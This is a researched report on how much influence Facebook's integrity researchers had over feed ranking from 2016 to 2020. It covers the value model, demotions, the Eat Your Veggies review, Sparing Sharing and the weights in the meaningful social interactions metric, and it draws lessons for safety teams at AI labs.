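# How much power internal integrity researchers had over social media ranking, and what it implies for safety teams at AI labs

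## How a feed is ranked and how a ranking change is approved

Social media companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter use software to rank the posts in each user's feed. They also employ integrity teams of engineers, data scientists and social researchers, who study harms on the platform, such as misinformation, harassment and spam, and propose ways to reduce them. Many of their proposals concern ranking, because posts near the top of a feed reach more people than posts near the bottom. Ranking also affects how often users come back, which matters a great deal to companies that depend on advertising. As a result, the people who studied harm and the people who ran the feed often wanted different things. From 2016 onward they argued about ranking at length, above all at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. The outcomes of those arguments, and who decided them, bear on how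 much say a safety team at an AI company can expect to have over what the company releases.

### From predictions to a score

On an average day more than 1,000 posts compete for a place in one person's Facebook feed. Facebook (2021) described in an engineering post how its software orders them. It first collects what the user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit, along with some older posts that the user missed. A lightweight model cuts the pile to about 500. For each of those, heavier machine-learning models estimate the chance that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post, commenting on it or sharing it. The industry's word for such actions is engagement. The software then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

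V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

In this formula, called the value model, V is the post's score, Y₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight on that action. Posts appear roughly in order of V, but a final pass breaks up runs of similar content, such as several videos in a row.

Machine learning models estimate the probabilities from records of users' past behavior, and people set the weights. Facebook wrote that it surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and takes the answers into account. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reconstructs a fuller version of the formula from public descriptions and leaked documents. In that version, the company also adjusts the sum for how close the user is to whoever posted. Narayanan attributes the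 reliance on engagement to convenience. Revenue and user happiness don't help decide which of two posts to show someone right now, whereas every post in every feed produces a record of whether the user reacted.

In an example with invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 20. The models predict that a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it, so its score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.30. Post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a comment, so its score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.65. The feed shows post B first, although the user is only half as likely to like it.

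Suppose post B is misleading. If it breaks the platform's written rules, the company can remove it. If it breaks no rule, or nobody has checked it yet, the company can still demote it, which means lowering its score so that fewer people see it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook AI researchers, lists clickbait, false news and "engagement bait" (posts that beg for likes or comments) as typical targets of demotion.

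In its simplest form, a demotion multiplies a post's final score by a number less than one. Halving post B's score leaves 0.325, which is still above post A's 0.30, so the user sees no difference. A 60 percent cut leaves 0.26, and post A moves up. The order changes here once the cut exceeds about 54 percent, and that threshold would vary with the other posts in the feed.

Facebook's staff also found that cutting a post's score did not always move it down the feed. Some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of a Washington Post investigation. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, using the company's word for political and social content. In a simulation that Narayanan built for the Knight First Amendment Institute, making a viral post 10 percent less visible barely changed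 its spread, but making it 20 percent less visible cut its reach tenfold. The simulation used a toy network, but it helps explain why staff could not predict a demotion's effect from its size.

The company could instead leave post B alone and lower the weight on comments. In the example, post A overtakes post B once that weight falls below 2.5. This change is much broader than a demotion, which affects only posts flagged by a classifier, a program trained to recognize some type of content. Changing a weight affects every post, in any of the more than 100 languages Facebook's users write in, without anyone having to judge the posts. It also affects every publisher and every team whose product depends on the feed, which is one reason the dispute over Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" weights between 2018 and 2020 was so hard fought.

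### Four levels at which a company can pursue a metric

People who accuse a platform of "maximizing engagement" may mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four meanings. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop of 18 people, with seven large platforms represented. The last column below adds what each level would offer a team that controlled it.

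| Level | What it is | Typical measures | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A total that a team or the whole company works toward | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Deciding what counts as success |
| Holdout goal | A team's target, usually over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get its new features | Change in daily users, views or quality | Deciding what other teams must deliver |
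| Launch test | An experiment on one change, usually for 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality | Deciding which changes pass |
| Ranking weight | A term in the value model | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Moving posts up or down directly |

A holdout is a random group of users who don't get a set of changes for months or years, so that the company can measure the long-term effects of those changes.

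If an integrity team discovers a problem with posts like B but controls nothing in the table, it can only present evidence and arguments to the people who make the decisions. It cannot lower the comment weight, because the ranking team owns the value model. It can ask the ranking team to run an experiment, but if the launch test measures only clicks and visits, a change that reduces both will look like a failure however much misinformation it removes. The ranking team's managers have little reason to make an exception, since their own half-year target is growth in daily users against the holdout. An executive who hears the appeal is responsible for company goals that don't mention misinformation.

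Cunningham and colleagues list quality measures at all four levels and report that most platforms gave quality substantial weight in ranking, accepting some loss of engagement at least in the short run. Integrity staff therefore often had a term in the ranking formula or a metric on the dashboard, but they usually had to negotiate how large that term could be.

### The path of a proposal

A proposal begins with a finding. Integrity researchers might measure prevalence, the share of content on the network that breaks the rules and that enforcement has missed. This measure is more meaningful if it counts views, since some posts have far larger audiences than others. Or they might survey users, as Meta did with TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), a continuing survey that asked people whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past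 seven days. The team then uses the finding to develop a remedy, such as demoting posts flagged by a new classifier or changing a ranking weight.

The change then goes through an A/B test, which compares a random group of users who get it with a group who don't. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, described this routine with help from Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018. Teams tried each new model on a small subset of users and tracked likes, comments and shares. They discarded the model if it reduced engagement too much; otherwise they deployed it and kept monitoring. Every few days, Gade's engineers received an alert that likes or comments were down, and then looked for the cause. According to Hao, models that caught forbidden content went through the same routine as models that reordered posts, so integrity work had to pass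 a test designed around engagement.

A ranking change can't launch if it worsens a guardrail metric, such as the number of daily users, by more than a set amount. In one of Narayanan's examples, Facebook trained models on survey answers to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world." The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version.

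Tests of this design measure lost usage better than broad social benefits. A large platform can detect a tiny fall in visits within two weeks, and it can also detect that users saw less nudity or fewer hoaxes. But in the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization typically moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most tests to detect. A Facebook document from 2020 described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." An integrity team that could state its case as a count of bad exposures therefore had evidence to weigh against the lost visits, while a team worried about the health of a democracy had much less.

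Longer experiments solve part of this problem. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which a two-week test would have missed. But running a test longer does not help with harms that spread, because an A/B test assumes that one user's behavior does not depend on another's. Narayanan points out that collective harms violate this assumption. If a false rumor damages an election, it does so for users in both groups, so the test shows almost no difference between them.

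After the test, the managers responsible for the product hold a launch review, where they decide whether to ship the change, shrink it, test it again or drop it. They have discretion in weighing the results, and may accept a loss on one measure for a gain on another. Integrity staff who lose at this stage can escalate the dispute to a more senior executive. At Facebook, the final person they could escalate to was Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, who took an interest in details. The leaked files include a discussion of his feedback on "soft actions," the measures that stop short of removing a post.

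### Where integrity staff sat

Some integrity engineers worked inside the team that built the feed. *Integrity 2022* (Garcia-Pueyo, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for an academic workshop, includes biographies of several. One led a News Feed group that worked to reduce negative experiences through ranking, and another built "content quality signals" into the ranking. Facebook had enough such people to hold an internal Integrity Week for more than 200 scientists and engineers. Staff in these posts could write code that changed the feed, but they also belonged to an organization whose success depended on the feed's growth.

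Others belonged to central groups that served several products. Fortune (2018) reported that in May 2018 Facebook put security, advertising and growth in one such group under Javier Olivan, who had led the growth team. Heath reported for The Information that the civic integrity team, which handled elections and politics, had roughly 300 people when Facebook dispersed it in late 2020 into a larger organization called Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen. A central group has its own line to senior management, and its researchers do not have to answer to the managers whose product they criticize. But it generally needs the agreement of the team that runs the feed to change the ranking.

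A few teams only gave advice. Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which included engineers and people with backgrounds in civil rights and ethics, advised product teams on potential harms until the company disbanded it (Engadget, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*). A spokesperson said Meta remained committed to the team's goals. In 2018 Facebook's chief technology officer asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of the company's machine-learning infrastructure, to start a group on the societal impact of its algorithms. The group, later named Responsible AI, had a vague mandate. Hao concluded that it concentrated on bias and left misinformation aside. She judged that it would have failed had it tried to tackle misinformation, because the remedies would have slowed growth.

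An organization chart therefore does not show how much a team could change. In this report, leverage means how much a team's findings change what the company ships, whatever its formal powers. Authority means a formal power to decide, block or delay that others must respect. An analyst whose graph persuades a vice president has leverage without authority. A reviewer who must sign off on every launch has authority, but she has little leverage if she approves everything.

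A proposal can have one of five outcomes. Suppose an integrity team asks for the 60 percent cut on posts like B. If the company ships it, the proposal is adopted. If the company ships a 30 percent cut instead, the proposal is adopted in weaker form, and on the invented numbers post B stays in first place with a score of 0.455. If the company ships the 60 percent cut only for the weeks around an election, the proposal is adopted temporarily. If the company says no, watches the problem continue for two years and then ships the cut, the proposal is adopted late. If the company never ships any version of the cut, the proposal is refused.

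### The leaked record and its limits

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic integrity. In 2021 she disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Congress received redacted copies, according to Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers*. She alleged that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly and knowingly put image and profit ahead of the public good. The Wall Street Journal published the first articles about the documents that September, and a consortium of other news outlets followed on October 25, according to The Columbian.

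Two collections now let readers check the journalists' work. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the cache at more than 1,300 documents. Gizmodo published part of it in batches, after a committee of outside experts helped to review and redact the documents. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab built FBarchive, which holds roughly 20,000 images of pages and screens and opened more widely in October 2023. Meta asked for more than 800 redactions to FBarchive. Harvard made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or outsiders, a university spokesman told Bajak (2023) in *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*. The scholar, Joan Donovan, accused Harvard's Kennedy School of dismantling her research team, which had planned a more open version of the archive, around the time that Zuckerberg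 and Priscilla Chan's foundation gave the university $500 million. The school denied any donor interference and said it had received none of the money.

New America's *Meta's Missteps* noted that many of the documents are conversations among employees on Workplace, the company's internal discussion board. They are candid but uneven as evidence. A launch announcement with test results is good evidence of what the company measured and shipped, while a post by one unhappy engineer mainly shows what that engineer thought. In a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranking increased use of the site while making friendship on it less meaningful, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin called the ranking files "unfiltered, if fragmented," and they withheld two parts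 of one series on the meaningful social interactions metric because of sensitive information. Narayanan found few documents dated after the first half of 2020, so he could not tell whether the company had made further large changes to the weights.

Interviews can supply what a memo leaves out, such as who spoke up in a meeting and what reason an executive gave. But many of Hao's sources asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation, which keeps readers from judging their motives or how close they were to events. The company's press office also arranged her access to executives and steered the conversations toward bias and away from misinformation.

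Court records are the other large source, especially for the years after Haugen left. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no employee would have leaked, and witnesses answer questions under oath. But a complaint is one side's argument, and the lawyers who write it quote what helps their case. Facebook made this point in 2019, when it said that documents from a suit by the app developer Six4Three told "only one side of the story" and left out important context. According to Euronews (2019), NBC News could not establish whether the set was complete, and Facebook declined to provide further evidence.

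All these routes share a selection problem, since leakers choose documents that alarm them and plaintiffs look for incriminating ones. Suppose a company adopted 90 of 100 integrity proposals without dispute and refused ten after bitter arguments. Most of the leaked memos would be about those ten, and a reader of the archive could easily conclude that the company refused nearly every proposal. The archive can also understate refusals, because an engineer who expects a refusal may never write the proposal down. For YouTube and Twitter, outsiders rely more on papers and posts that the companies or their staff chose to publish, which are likely to overrepresent successes. None of this material can be used to estimate the share of proposals that any company adopted.

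Facebook's leaders not only pointed to gaps but also accused the press of misrepresenting the company. On an earnings call the day the consortium published, Zuckerberg described the coverage as "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture." CNN (2021) reported his remarks and put the number of stories that day at more than 50. A few weeks earlier, Nick Clegg, then the vice president for global affairs, had accused the Wall Street Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations," Gizmodo reported.

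The objection that the files were used selectively weakens any claim about how often Facebook ignored its researchers, but it matters much less for a claim about one decision where the files contain the finding, the proposal and the reply. The published collections also include launch announcements for changes that integrity staff wanted, such as one that replaced a ranking term for political and health posts, as well as refusals. If a memo is misleading without its context, Meta has that context and can publish it.

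## 2016 to 2018: polarization research and the executive review of ranking proposals

A 2016 internal Facebook presentation, credited to the company researcher and sociologist Monica Lee, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made its findings public in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian posts swamped the groups, most of which were private or secret, and a few hyperactive users had disproportionate influence. According to Lee, Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover," led to 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups.

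The 64 percent figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came from Facebook's recommendations. It does not measure what share of the recommended groups were extremist, or how many people would have found these groups without help. Horwitz and Seetharaman give no matching figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64 percent of joins to gardening groups, the tools did not favor extremist groups in particular. Even then, Facebook was suggesting extremist groups to people who went on to join them, and it could have stopped.

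Facebook declined to tell the Journal how it had responded to the presentation. Other employees said the problem extended beyond Germany and beyond groups. In February 2021 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for a copy (*E&C Leaders Demand Answers from Facebook for Knowingly Permitting Extremism & Disinformation*). At a House hearing the next month, Zuckerberg said he had seen the study but did not say when. By then Facebook had stopped recommending civic and political groups. It did so temporarily in the United States in 2020, then kept the policy and extended it worldwide in early 2021, according to its written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Meta, 2023). The published accounts mention no specific proposal attached to Lee's finding. If the eventual change counts as the remedy, Facebook adopted it more than four years after the finding.

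### Common Ground and the first integrity teams

After the 2016 US election, Facebook went through a "soul-searching period," according to Eli Pariser, who had spoken to company officials about polarization. In 2017 it created integrity teams in several parts of the company, along with a task force named Common Ground that drew on several departments. Chris Cox, the chief product officer and one of Zuckerberg's top deputies, championed the work. In 2018, one team wrote on a slide for senior executives, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

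The Common Ground team took on polarization directly. Its data scientists found that some groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. In other groups, members seemed to pick up a habit of fighting, spreading falsehoods or demonizing outsiders. The team decided that the problem was people vilifying their opponents, and it ruled out any product meant to change people's beliefs.

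The team's proposals were fairly modest. Under one, if two members of a parenting group fought about vaccines, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup or limit how often people posted on the topic. Another would have changed the recommendation software to show people a wider range of groups. In a mid-2018 document, the team warned that such features might reduce engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that Facebook would have to "take a moral stance." It also wanted to partner with academics and nonprofits because it thought changes to public conversation would lack credibility if they came from Facebook alone.

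The integrity teams came to the same problem indirectly. They were assigned to fight fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts, and looked for ways to reduce the reach of all four. News Feed scientists soon found that a small group of hyperpartisan users accounted for a disproportionate share of the bad behavior. They also found that in the United States the far right had a larger network of accounts and publishers than the far left, which outside observers were reporting too.

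This second finding made even an apolitical rule politically awkward. In a hypothetical case where 300 far-right pages and 100 far-left pages each publish ten clickbait posts a week, demoting all clickbait equally would affect 3,000 posts on the right and 1,000 on the left. An engineer could call the rule neutral because it treats the same conduct the same way, while a conservative publisher could call it biased because his side loses more traffic. The integrity teams faced this disagreement whenever they took a ranking proposal to the rest of the company.

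### How "Eat Your Veggies" worked

Facebook employees nicknamed the vetting process for these proposals "Eat Your Veggies". According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, a team with a significant new integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and had to win over representatives of the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If the participants could not agree, they wrote up the competing views and sent them to Zuckerberg, who decided.

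Many proposals never got that far. People familiar with the process told the Journal that disapproval from the policy or communications department could be enough to stop a project. Delay also favored whoever objected, because the feed stayed as it was until everyone agreed or Zuckerberg ruled.

The most important reviewer was Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, whose department dealt with governments. He had been a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush. He became more involved in ranking after Facebook was accused in 2016 of suppressing conservative outlets in its list of trending news. An internal review did not substantiate the accusations, but they hurt the company's reputation among conservatives. *Facebook gave companies 'intrusive' access to private messages and personal data*, Fox News' shortened reprint of a December 2018 Journal report, describes how Kaplan had gained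 a say in whether some News Feed products launched, a decision that had long belonged to engineers and product teams. He had used his influence to postpone or kill projects that might upset conservatives, according to people familiar with the decisions.

Lindsey Shepard, a product-marketing director who helped set up the review process, defended it most fully. She said it arose from reasonable concerns that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. In her account, engineers used to autonomy had "over-rotated a bit" after the election in trying to fix Facebook's perceived flaws, and the meetings kept that in check. Kaplan said that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion. Where he had resisted, he said, he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process by asking whether a change would work and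 what else it might do. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, the company's reply to the Journal, called it a rigorous process for vetting new products. He wrote that Facebook had introduced it because critics, including the press, had said that technology companies failed to anticipate unintended uses of their products.

These reasons deserve some weight. A few engineers could change what about two billion people saw, and outsiders had few ways to check their work. Zuckerberg told lawmakers in April 2018 that concerns about liberal bias at the company were fair, because Silicon Valley was "an extremely left-leaning place." A review that makes engineers explain a change's side effects to people who don't share their assumptions can catch mistakes.

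Critics mainly objected to who did the reviewing. In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked memo from December 2020, a departing Facebook employee wrote that public policy staff still took part in reviews of all significant launches in News Feed and recommendations. The reviewers often focused on how a launch would affect politicians and major news sources. The employee quoted Alex Stamos, the former chief security officer, who had objected that one department was responsible both for the platform's rules and for "keeping governments happy." The employee wanted a firewall that would let policy staff maintain relationships with governments and explain decisions to them, but no longer take part in making those decisions.

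Colleagues debated this in the comments. One pointed out that Twitter already separated the two functions. Another thought the author was probably right but worried that following the advice could hasten the company's demise and end the other good it did. A third objected that Facebook was already intervening too much in what people said.

Under Eat Your Veggies, a team that wanted to reduce harm had to answer questions about politics and publicity. Rosen and the memo's author both described a wider cross-department review that also covered changes unrelated to integrity, but for years the review mostly checked whether a change would cause the company trouble externally. In its 2023 answers, Meta described a later process, called Integrity Review, in which staff from several departments assess many proposed product changes against integrity criteria before launch. This process requires the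 team that wants to ship a new feature to answer questions about harm.

### Sparing Sharing

The best-documented proposal to go through the review came from Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system. Cox recruited him to lead the News Feed integrity team in January 2017, and within a few months Gomez Uribe was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users.

His team had found that these users strongly influenced what other people saw. Facebook's software used total likes, comments and shares to judge what to recommend, so someone who reacted to 1,500 posts supplied a hundred times as many signals as someone who reacted to 15. Horwitz, in *Broken Code*, his 2023 book about the company, compared this to a democracy in which people may vote as often as they like. The heaviest users were also much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day,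 which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

Facebook had already acted on a narrower version of this finding. In *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*, Adam Mosseri (2017), then the vice president in charge of News Feed, announced that the company would demote links from a "tiny group" of people who shared vast numbers of public posts, because those links tended to include clickbait and misinformation. Fortune (2017) reported that the threshold was more than 50 posts a day and that the change affected about 0.1 percent of people. It did not apply to their photos or other posts.

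Gomez Uribe's proposal, "Sparing Sharing," went further. It would have reduced the spread of any content that hyperactive users disproportionately favored, whoever had posted it. It would have most affected material popular with the far left and far right, and users in the middle would have gained influence. In *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, a review of Horwitz's book, Barrett (2024) quotes Horwitz as writing that the change "produced integrity gains almost across the board." Heavy users were more inclined to share misinformation, hate speech and clickbait, so the change reduced all three. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would make it harder to manipulate the platform as Russia had in 2016.

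Kaplan and other senior executives objected. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked the team to imagine a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to sell cookies. He said Sparing Sharing would unfairly hold them back. He later told the Journal that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followings. Horwitz also reported a more openly political objection, that the change would hit conservative publishers and activists hardest.

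The Girl Scout example is fair, because heavy use is a crude sign of abuse and some heavy users are sincere. It is a weaker argument for leaving the feed unchanged, because the troop could still have posted about its cookies, and its members would only have lost some of their extra influence over what strangers saw. Meta later published a rule, *Inauthentic sharing*, that avoids this problem by reducing the distribution of artificially boosted posts, such as those that many seemingly independent pages "hyper-share" in coordination. That rule would not affect a real scout troop, but it also would not reduce the reach of a sincere partisan who constantly shares false stories.

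The dispute reached Zuckerberg in late 2017. By Horwitz's account, Zuckerberg listened for about ten minutes and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 percent. He also asked them not to bring him something like that again. In this report's terms, Facebook adopted the proposal in weaker form.

An 80 percent cut to the weighting may remove more than 80 percent of the benefit. If the original version had lowered a post's score by 25 percent, the approved version would have lowered it by 5 percent. Narayanan's simulation suggested that a reduction that small might barely slow a viral post. Horwitz concluded that what remained of Sparing Sharing "wasn't going to meaningfully change the platform."

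The proposal is better documented than the exact instruction. Gomez Uribe confirmed to the Journal that he had advocated Sparing Sharing, and Zuckerberg told the House in 2021 that he had reviewed it among many other proposals. The 80 percent figure comes from people briefed on the meeting. Asked about it at the hearing, Zuckerberg said, "I don't remember that specifically." When Senator Chris Coons raised Sparing Sharing by name in written questions, Meta replied that it wanted the feed to represent the whole community and "not only individuals excessively sharing lots of content," but did not say what had happened to the proposal.

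Gomez Uribe left Facebook within the year. He told the Journal he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics. He said that his proposals did affect conservatives more in the United States, but that the opposite was true in other countries.

### Refusals, partial wins and the reasons behind them

Two other proposals failed outright. One was a classifier to recognize hyperpolarized content, which the company dropped after negative reviews from the policy team. The integrity team also proposed demoting political clickbait more heavily than other clickbait, but the Eat Your Veggies reviewers refused. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) describes the general clickbait system Facebook already had. Staff had labeled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait if they withheld necessary information and exaggerated the article's contents,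 and the software looked for phrases common in those headlines.

Other proposals survived with changes. Facebook agreed to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, not just partisans. It also penalized publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent readers to pages overloaded with ads. Horwitz and Seetharaman count these as partial victories, but they don't report how strong the original versions were, so the size of the concession is unknown. The penalties lasted. In *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019), Facebook promised further penalties for "repeat offenders," and in 2023 Meta wrote that penalties for repeatedly sharing false content ran for 90 days. But policy staff were still contesting individual penalties in 2020.

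Rosen replied that the Journal had focused on "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. He cited the fact-checking Facebook introduced in December 2016, its demotion of clickbait and misleading links, and its limits on which groups it recommended. These changes are good evidence that the company did not refuse everything. But Rosen did not dispute the account of Sparing Sharing or explain the two refusals.

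The available accounts don't show that concern for growth drove all of these decisions. The recorded objections to Sparing Sharing were about fairness to publishers and, by Horwitz's account, about conservatives in particular. Fear of bias claims was also one reason Facebook shelved Common Ground, according to the Journal's 2018 report. The public record shows which department objected to the polarization classifier, but not why. Common Ground did warn that its ideas could reduce engagement, and executives may have had growth in mind without saying so, but nothing in these accounts of the Sparing Sharing meeting suggests that lost engagement decided the outcome.

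The two objections call for different remedies. If a product manager refuses a change because people will visit less often, it can help to agree beforehand on how much engagement the company will give up for a given reduction in harm, or to run a longer test to see whether the loss persists. Neither would have satisfied a policy executive who expected a backlash from conservative publishers. To address that objection, the company would have needed to decide whether a rule that applies the same standard to everyone is acceptable when one party breaks it more often. It could also have measured the effects in several countries, as Gomez Uribe's complaint implies, and let policy staff advise on changes but not block them.

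Kaplan also considered efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic," according to people familiar with his comments, and neither remedy addresses that objection. He had reason to ask who had given Facebook the job of improving political discussion. Common Ground's search for outside partners was a partial answer, but the company was in a poor position to find them by the summer of 2018, when employees wrote in a presentation that "people don't trust us."

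### The September 2018 reorganization

Much of that distrust came from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 Facebook disclosed that the political consultancy had improperly obtained data about tens of millions of its users. Pariser thought the company then became defensive because it had decided the press would hate it whatever it did. Late that summer Facebook shelved Common Ground after more than a year of research and discussion.

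In September Facebook reorganized the News Feed team. Managers told employees that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value," according to people who were present. If users wanted to see or post hostile content about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress it unless it broke a specific rule. Zuckerberg took a similar position in public the following year, saying the company would remove content that violated its standards but otherwise take a hands-off approach where possible. Facebook continued its existing demotions of things like clickbait, but making public debate less hostile was no longer a stated goal of the team that would have to build any proposal for doing so. The company had meanwhile rebuilt the feed around "meaningful social interactions." Rosen would cite this redesign as a measure against polarization, and integrity staff would soon be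 trying to change it.

Cox left several months after the reorganization, following disagreements over Facebook's move toward private encrypted messaging. People involved in the work told the Journal that the researchers had lost most of their disputes over ranking even with his support. He had been able to argue for them at Zuckerberg's level, and after he left they had no senior advocate. The Common Ground team disbanded. The integrity teams continued, but many of their senior members left the company or moved to Instagram.

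## 2018 to 2020: the fight over the weights in the meaningful social interactions formula

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Engineers built the new feed to increase a metric called "meaningful social interactions," or MSI, which gave points for comments, reshares, reactions and likes. Unlike Sparing Sharing, which was meant to limit the influence of the heaviest users, MSI changed how much everyone's comments and shares counted. For the next three years, integrity staff kept asking the company to revise the formula.

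### Why Facebook wanted more interaction

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change as good for users. He wrote that research linked connecting with people to long-term happiness and health, while passively watching videos or reading articles might not have the same effects. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. WGBH (2018) reported that he also had a business argument, which was that time spent interacting with people was more profitable for Facebook than time spent passively watching video.

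Employees knew that the company had a more pressing reason for the change: it feared that users might eventually stop coming. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 article for the Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that "original broadcast" posts, the photos and updates that people create themselves, had been declining for years. Facebook's teams never established the cause, though they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. In an internal training video, one employee gave both motives, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

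The two motives were compatible as long as people valued the interactions that brought them back. An argument with a stranger might bring someone back five times in an afternoon and leave them feeling worse, but a formula that counted comments would score it as a success.

### Points set in a little over a month

The News Feed team adopted the goal in November 2017 and had to settle the weights by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 report for CNN Business, quotes an internal note dated December 21 in which staff asked how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month."

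Part of their answer came from a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having a post reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The team also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. Those predictions were a reasonable guide for reversing a decline in posting, but weak evidence of whether the feedback was pleasant to receive.

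For the first half of 2018, the team settled on these points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had at least five "tokens," or roughly five words. Staff then multiplied the total by a number for the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

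Facebook told Metz that it had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch and had drawn on considerable internal and external research. A spokeswoman also said MSI was no "sea change," since ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought such a switch needed "thousands of different ways of testing it."

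MSI points measured success and were separate from the ranking weights in the value model, though press accounts often describe the two as a single formula. The points count interactions that have already happened, so a company can total them for the whole site or for one group in an experiment. Ranking weights apply to predictions the software makes before it shows anyone a post. The two were closely related because the ranking team tuned the feed to raise the MSI total. But staff could change either one alone, and the directory of leaked files by Cameron and colleagues lists changes to the MSI metric separately from ranking launches.

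Ignoring the relationship multipliers, a vacation photo with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160 points. A post about a local political quarrel with 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 significant comments would earn 40 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 440 points, although it drew 70 interactions and the photo drew 102.

If angry reactions earned nothing, the quarrel would still have 340 points, more than twice the photo's total. The photo would come out ahead only if the value of a comment also fell from 30 points to less than 7.5. Comments therefore matter more than anger here, but anger matters too. If comments earned nothing and each angry reaction still earned five points, the quarrel would lead by 140 to 100.

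The relationship multipliers could have changed the result. If every interaction on the political post had come from strangers, its score would have fallen from 440 points to 132, fewer than the photo earned from friends. Resharing probably weakened this effect, because once a friend reshares a stranger's post, the people arguing in the comments may well be friends too.

### What staff learned after the launch

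MSI mostly had the effect on usage that Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz reported that in tests run in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and generally improved the number of daily users. They also wrote that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cited a November 2019 research note according to which MSI had increased the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018.

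Facebook adjusted fairly quickly where the metric reduced usage. In April 2018, staff found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits much.

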